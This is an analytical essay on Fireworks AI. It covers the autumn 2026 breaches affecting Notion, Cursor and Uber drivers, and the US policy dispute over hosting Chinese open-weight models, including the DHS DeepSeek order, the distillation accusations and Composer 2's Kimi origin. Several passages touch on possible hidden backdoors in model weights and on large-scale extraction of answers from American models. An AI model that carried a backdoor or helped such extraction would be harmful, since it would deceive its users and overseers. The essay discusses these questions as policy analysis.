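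Both accounts can be true. Fireworks' zero-retention promise covers live requests, which its servers process and then discard. Notion's chats appear to have been in stored files, since Notion reported deleting all its data from Fireworks' systems on 4 November. Notion also used Fireworks to serve open-weight models inside its product and said the incident affected only the Insights feature. That supports Fireworks' claim about live requests, but a user whose chat was stolen would reasonably say that a prompt had leaked.

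Notion also had to wait to learn what the attackers had taken. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that they had taken a small set of data, which Notion found to be synthetic test material. Four days later Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached customer data. It did not confirm the final list until 8 November, fifteen days after the second break-in. Gonzales (2026), in *Notion Breach Fallout*, reported that Notion had since also found exposed keys for third-party services.

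Cursor had relied on Fireworks to keep its users' code away from DeepSeek, but the break-in exposed some of Cursor's data in another way. Cursor said in *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, that an attacker had obtained a key it had issued to Fireworks. The key gave access to a store of records from coding sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor shared with Fireworks and had permission to use for training. A few of the records contained working credentials, which the attacker used to get into other systems, including those holding old source code and customer support emails.

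From there the attacker placed a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. It was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received it. Cursor said live requests were not exposed and customers using its Privacy Mode did not lose prompts or code. Cursor still moved all its inference away from Fireworks, and Notion stopped serving open-weight models there.

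The largest known group of victims is about 150,000 Uber drivers. Attackers stole their names, addresses and licence numbers from an outside provider, according to Arghire's *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People* (2026). Lilly identified the provider as Fireworks in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026). On 17 November a former driver filed a proposed class action in California, alleging that Fireworks had failed to protect images of the licences, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026). The claim has not been proven in court.

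These cases suggest a limit to Qiao's assurance that has little to do with China. The published notices give no reason to think that attackers would have gotten a single contract the lawyer sent through the ordinary inference service for a summary. But if the firm had uploaded a thousand old contracts to train its own model, they would have been the kind of data that attackers took. Yet in the same interview, Qiao told SuperDataScience that more than 90% of the world's data is private and that companies should use theirs to keep improving their models. Fireworks says that one of its training tools, the Training SDK, stores no customer data by default, and it temporarily closed self-service uploads and downloads of datasets for its other training service, according to DoNews.

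## The American dispute over Chinese models and Qiao's part in it

Qiao has said less about the politics of Chinese models than about their cost or security. She gives no view in any of her full transcripts on whether the United States should restrict them. She often argues that companies should own the models they depend on, and the suppliers she warns about are the big closed laboratories.

### Owning and renting

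In *Why Product-Market Fit Can Bankrupt a GenAI Startup*, Se asked Qiao why Chinese companies such as Zhipu, now Z.ai, connect open models with their hopes for artificial general intelligence, whereas Meta had become more cautious. The question gave Qiao an opening to talk about geopolitics, but she did not bring up the Chinese government. She named only two companies, Meta and Google, before turning to open models in general. She said people at Meta were debating whether to put product revenue first or build an ecosystem around the company's Llama models, and added, "That's just business strategy." The same explanation could apply to Chinese laboratories, since published weights reach American customers who would never send data to China, but Qiao did not make that argument.

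Qiao has said more about ownership. In January 2026, *Renting Intelligence is a Losing Game; Successful Enterprises Will Own It* (Qiao, 2026) argued for "autonomous intelligence", her name for a model that keeps changing as people use the product around it. In June the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, citing security concerns, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). Qiao responded with an article on X called "Owning vs. Renting Intelligence", whose opening lines appear in a repost, *Own the intelligence. Don't offload it* (elvis, 2026). "Mythos got shut down this week," she wrote, adding that whether readers agreed with the decision was "almost beside the point". She was concerned that a company built on a model it did not control was suddenly exposed.

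The example supports only part of her argument. Anthropic could withdraw Mythos from everyone because it had kept the weights, while DeepSeek cannot recall copies of V3. Open weights also let a customer change hosts, as Cursor did after the October break-ins. But the pressure on Anthropic came from the US government, which also has power over American hosts, so owning a model protects a company much less from its own government than from its supplier.

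Qiao put the choice more starkly in Fireworks' July funding announcement, which Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan also published. She described one future in which "a few big labs" own intelligence and everyone else rents it, and another in which every company builds its own. In her talk on post-training, which Sequoia Capital published without a date, she mentioned a week of "rallying and support across the open model alliance". She said the alliance ran deep because each company has its own judgment and taste, which it cannot easily put into someone else's API. Her remark about that week fits the industry letters of late July, though she named no letter and did not mention China.

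The agenda for Qiao's episode of the podcast 20VC includes the question of whether businesses should trust Chinese open models "With Their Most Sensitive Data", and a later entry in the chapter list is about whether the West can build infrastructure as fast as China. These titles show the topics covered but not Qiao's answers.

### Kimi K3 and two letters

That episode came out on 20 July 2026, just as the dispute was becoming public. A few days earlier, Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, which O'Brien (2026), in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment*, presented as a rival to the best American models at half the price. The saving per task was much smaller. K3 revived efforts within the Trump administration to keep Chinese models out of American companies, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. Officials had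 considered several measures in 2025, but colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked them all. Some of those colleagues had since left.

Start-ups objected first. On 22 July the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump and two senior officials, asking for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. Constantin (2026) reports in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* that nearly 200 start-ups backed the letter, including the investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. It is unclear whether Fireworks signed.

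Fireworks did sign the larger industry letter, dated 24 July. The August list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Fireworks and its customers Notion, Genspark and Factory. The letter began with 25 companies, none of which sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). By 2 August it had 235, including OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

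The signatories asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers and opposed "premature restrictions on open models". They accepted that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. The word "China" does not appear in their text. By signing, Fireworks publicly opposed restrictions on open models in general, which would include Chinese ones, but its signature is weaker evidence of what Qiao thinks about DeepSeek or Moonshot.

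### The distillation accusation

The industry letter also defends distillation, in which Fireworks has a direct interest because it sells the tools for it. In the Sequoia talk, Qiao recommended distillation for customers whose models are too slow or expensive to serve. Those customers can start from open models whose licences allow distillation. American officials object instead to the mass collection of answers from closed models whose terms forbid using them to build competitors.

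The accusation grew through the year. The State Department sent its diplomats a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and told them to raise the subject with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems and that the government could sanction the companies responsible, Tom's Hardware reported. On 8 September a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction,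 according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied the earlier accusations.

The alleged billions of tokens would be enough to matter in post-training, which needs far less text than the trillions of tokens used in V3's pre-training. DeepSeek trained its small distilled versions of R1 on about 800,000 examples, which would total four billion tokens if each example averaged 5,000. The alleged quantity does not show how much of any model's ability came from American answers, and it would not account for V3's efficient design.

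The accusation creates a legal and commercial risk for a host. A company might hesitate to build a product on weights whose maker could soon face sanctions, even though the accusation doesn't affect where a customer's prompts go.

### What each measure would require of Fireworks

Axios reported that the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered issuing an official warning in 2025 about the threat from Chinese laboratories. The warning would not have required companies to do anything, so Fireworks could have ignored it, but its customers' lawyers might have taken it seriously. One of Axios' sources expected this kind of gradual pressure, through warnings, purchasing rules and public campaigns, to last longer than a ban.

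The Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. A source told Axios that this would effectively cut off American access without a licence. But the list mainly controls what companies send to a listed organisation, and a host that downloads public weights sends it nothing. Commerce listed Zhipu in January 2025, and Fireworks and other American hosts still offered its later GLM models. A listing would restrict Fireworks more if it wanted to send controlled technology to a laboratory, for example while working with it to adapt a model to American chips. Treasury sanctions could go further by barring payments and most other dealings with the laboratory.

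Supply-chain rules could apply directly to hosting Chinese models. In the summer of 2025, Commerce circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open models, according to Axios, which does not name the legal power involved. One possibility is Commerce's power to ban or set conditions on transactions in technology from countries it considers adversaries. Commerce used that power in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. A similar rule for models could force Fireworks to remove DeepSeek and Kimi from its catalogue, and perhaps to stop serving customers' adapted versions.

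The White House also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Fireworks can guarantee that its servers do not pass prompts to DeepSeek. It could not honestly guarantee that the weights contain no backdoor, because no known test can rule one out. The October break-ins, which had no known connection with Chinese models, suggest that the liability might have been as hard to accept. Amazon and Microsoft could bear that risk more easily, so the order might have moved Chinese models to the largest clouds rather than off American servers.

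### The order against DeepSeek

In an official notice, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so hosting the weights in Virginia would not obviously exempt a product. Most of the risks DHS lists concern DeepSeek's own apps and its servers in China, but DHS adds that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

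The order became public on 19 October, when Chen (2026) reported it in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, and the notice appeared in the Federal Register the next day. The order is dated 24 July, as is the industry letter. Agencies have 60 days to request an exception, but the notice does not give a start date for that period. The period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice, if it is counted from the date of the order, or ends on 19 December if it is counted from publication.

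The Chinese state magazine Beijing Review gives a broadly accurate account of the order's scope. But Li (2026), in *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the bill*, overstates the effect on private companies. Li's main example is Lindy.ai, a San Francisco start-up that switched from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's V4 and cut its inference costs to a tenth. The order does not stop a private company from making that switch. Under the 2020 rule behind such orders, published in the Federal Register, they apply to private organisations only as federal contractors or subcontractors.

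Fireworks therefore has to keep DeepSeek's models out of anything it supplies to a civilian agency, directly or through a contractor, unless the agency obtains an exception. It can still sell them to everyone else. Contractors may have a harder task. After the first order under the same law, which concerned the software company Acronis, the National Law Review advised contractors to make a reasonable inquiry into whether they sold or used Acronis products, and noted that the government had not defined "use". A contractor whose programmers rely on a coding tool would need to know which model it runs. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, also noted that third-party uses are difficult to track.

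Other restrictions are similarly limited. A December 2025 law targets the use of DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny. LexBlog reported that Texas, New York and Virginia had already acted against its use in state government. In early December 2026, no federal rule prevented Fireworks from hosting Chinese models for private customers.

### Composer 2

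A Chinese model can easily go unnoticed inside an American product. In March 2026, Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed the connection after users found references to Kimi and asked for an explanation, as eWeek reported in *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. That split measures training effort, not how much of the original model's behaviour, including any fault in its weights, survived the extra training.

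BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that Moonshot's staff also found that Composer 2 and Kimi used the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Laboratories usually build their own tokenizers, so an exact match is strong evidence of a shared origin, though most customers would never think to check for one.

Fireworks was the link between the two companies. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Fireworks' platform to train K2.5 further with reinforcement learning and to run the resulting model, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Fireworks' agreement also seems to have settled a licensing problem. K2.5's licence requires products above a certain number of users or level of revenue to display the model's name prominently. Robinson said that Cursor complied through its partner agreements. The terms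 are private, so it is unclear whether Moonshot received money.

Composer 2 is a good example of what Qiao means by ownership, and of the dependence on other developers that the word can hide. Cursor trained and controlled its own version, which Moonshot could not switch off, but it still needed a strong base model from another company. In the Sequoia talk, Qiao praised the progress "from Composer to Composer 2.5" as proof that a company can compete with the frontier laboratories, but she named neither Kimi nor Moonshot. Cursor has since begun training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

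The DHS order would not cover Composer 2, because it names DeepSeek and its affiliates but not Moonshot, whose model Cursor started from. If Cursor had started from DeepSeek's V3 instead, a civilian agency would have had to remove the tool or seek an exception, though the tool's interface would not have shown staff the DeepSeek connection.

### Restrict, test or leave open

One argument for restriction concerns Fireworks' own business. Bresnick (2026), writing with Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. China cannot make enough advanced chips even for its own companies. But Fireworks and its competitors Together AI and Baseten run Chinese models on American chips, and at least 16 providers based outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model. Bresnick and colleagues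 say that serving these models adds to China's influence and earns money for its laboratories, while the administration wants the world to choose American models.

They are right that hosts help these models to spread. Whether they are right about money depends on the licence. Under R1's MIT licence Fireworks owes DeepSeek nothing, whereas Moonshot may well earn income from its partnership. A ban on American hosts would leave the weights available to hosts elsewhere, many of which use American chips. In November Commerce issued a rule against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips outside China. That could slow the training of new Chinese models, but it does not appear to stop Fireworks from running finished ones for American customers.

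Supporters of restriction can also point to the distillation accusation and the poor results of DeepSeek's models in government security tests. Both better support acting against particular companies or uses than banning every Chinese model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and told Axios that the claims of Chinese backdoors were a misconception. Researchers have found no backdoors in DeepSeek's weights, but that isn't enough evidence to justify Huang's confidence.

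The main arguments for leaving access open are price and competition. Axios described powerful American alternatives as limited at best. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June, scored 47.7 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 53.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. If hosts had to drop Chinese models, many customers would have to accept a weaker open model or pay for a closed one. That would benefit the sellers of closed models, although OpenAI, one of those sellers, signed the industry letter, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing".

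Anthropic did not sign the letter. Forlini reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open models as protectionist and ineffective, but wanted limits on chip exports to China, action against distillation and stronger safety testing for both open and closed models. He also doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Forlini observed that everyone in the debate had a business interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic competes with those models. Fireworks' interest is at least as direct, since most of the models on its main price list are Chinese.

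Testing all models alike avoids judging a model by its nationality, and open weights make testing easier in one way, because the government can download them without the developer's help. American laboratories can give officials a model before its release, however, while a Chinese laboratory has little reason to, and testers might not get the weights until the public does. Fireworks was selling R1 within a week of its release. A rule that required testing first would make Fireworks wait, while anyone with enough GPUs could already be running the same weights.
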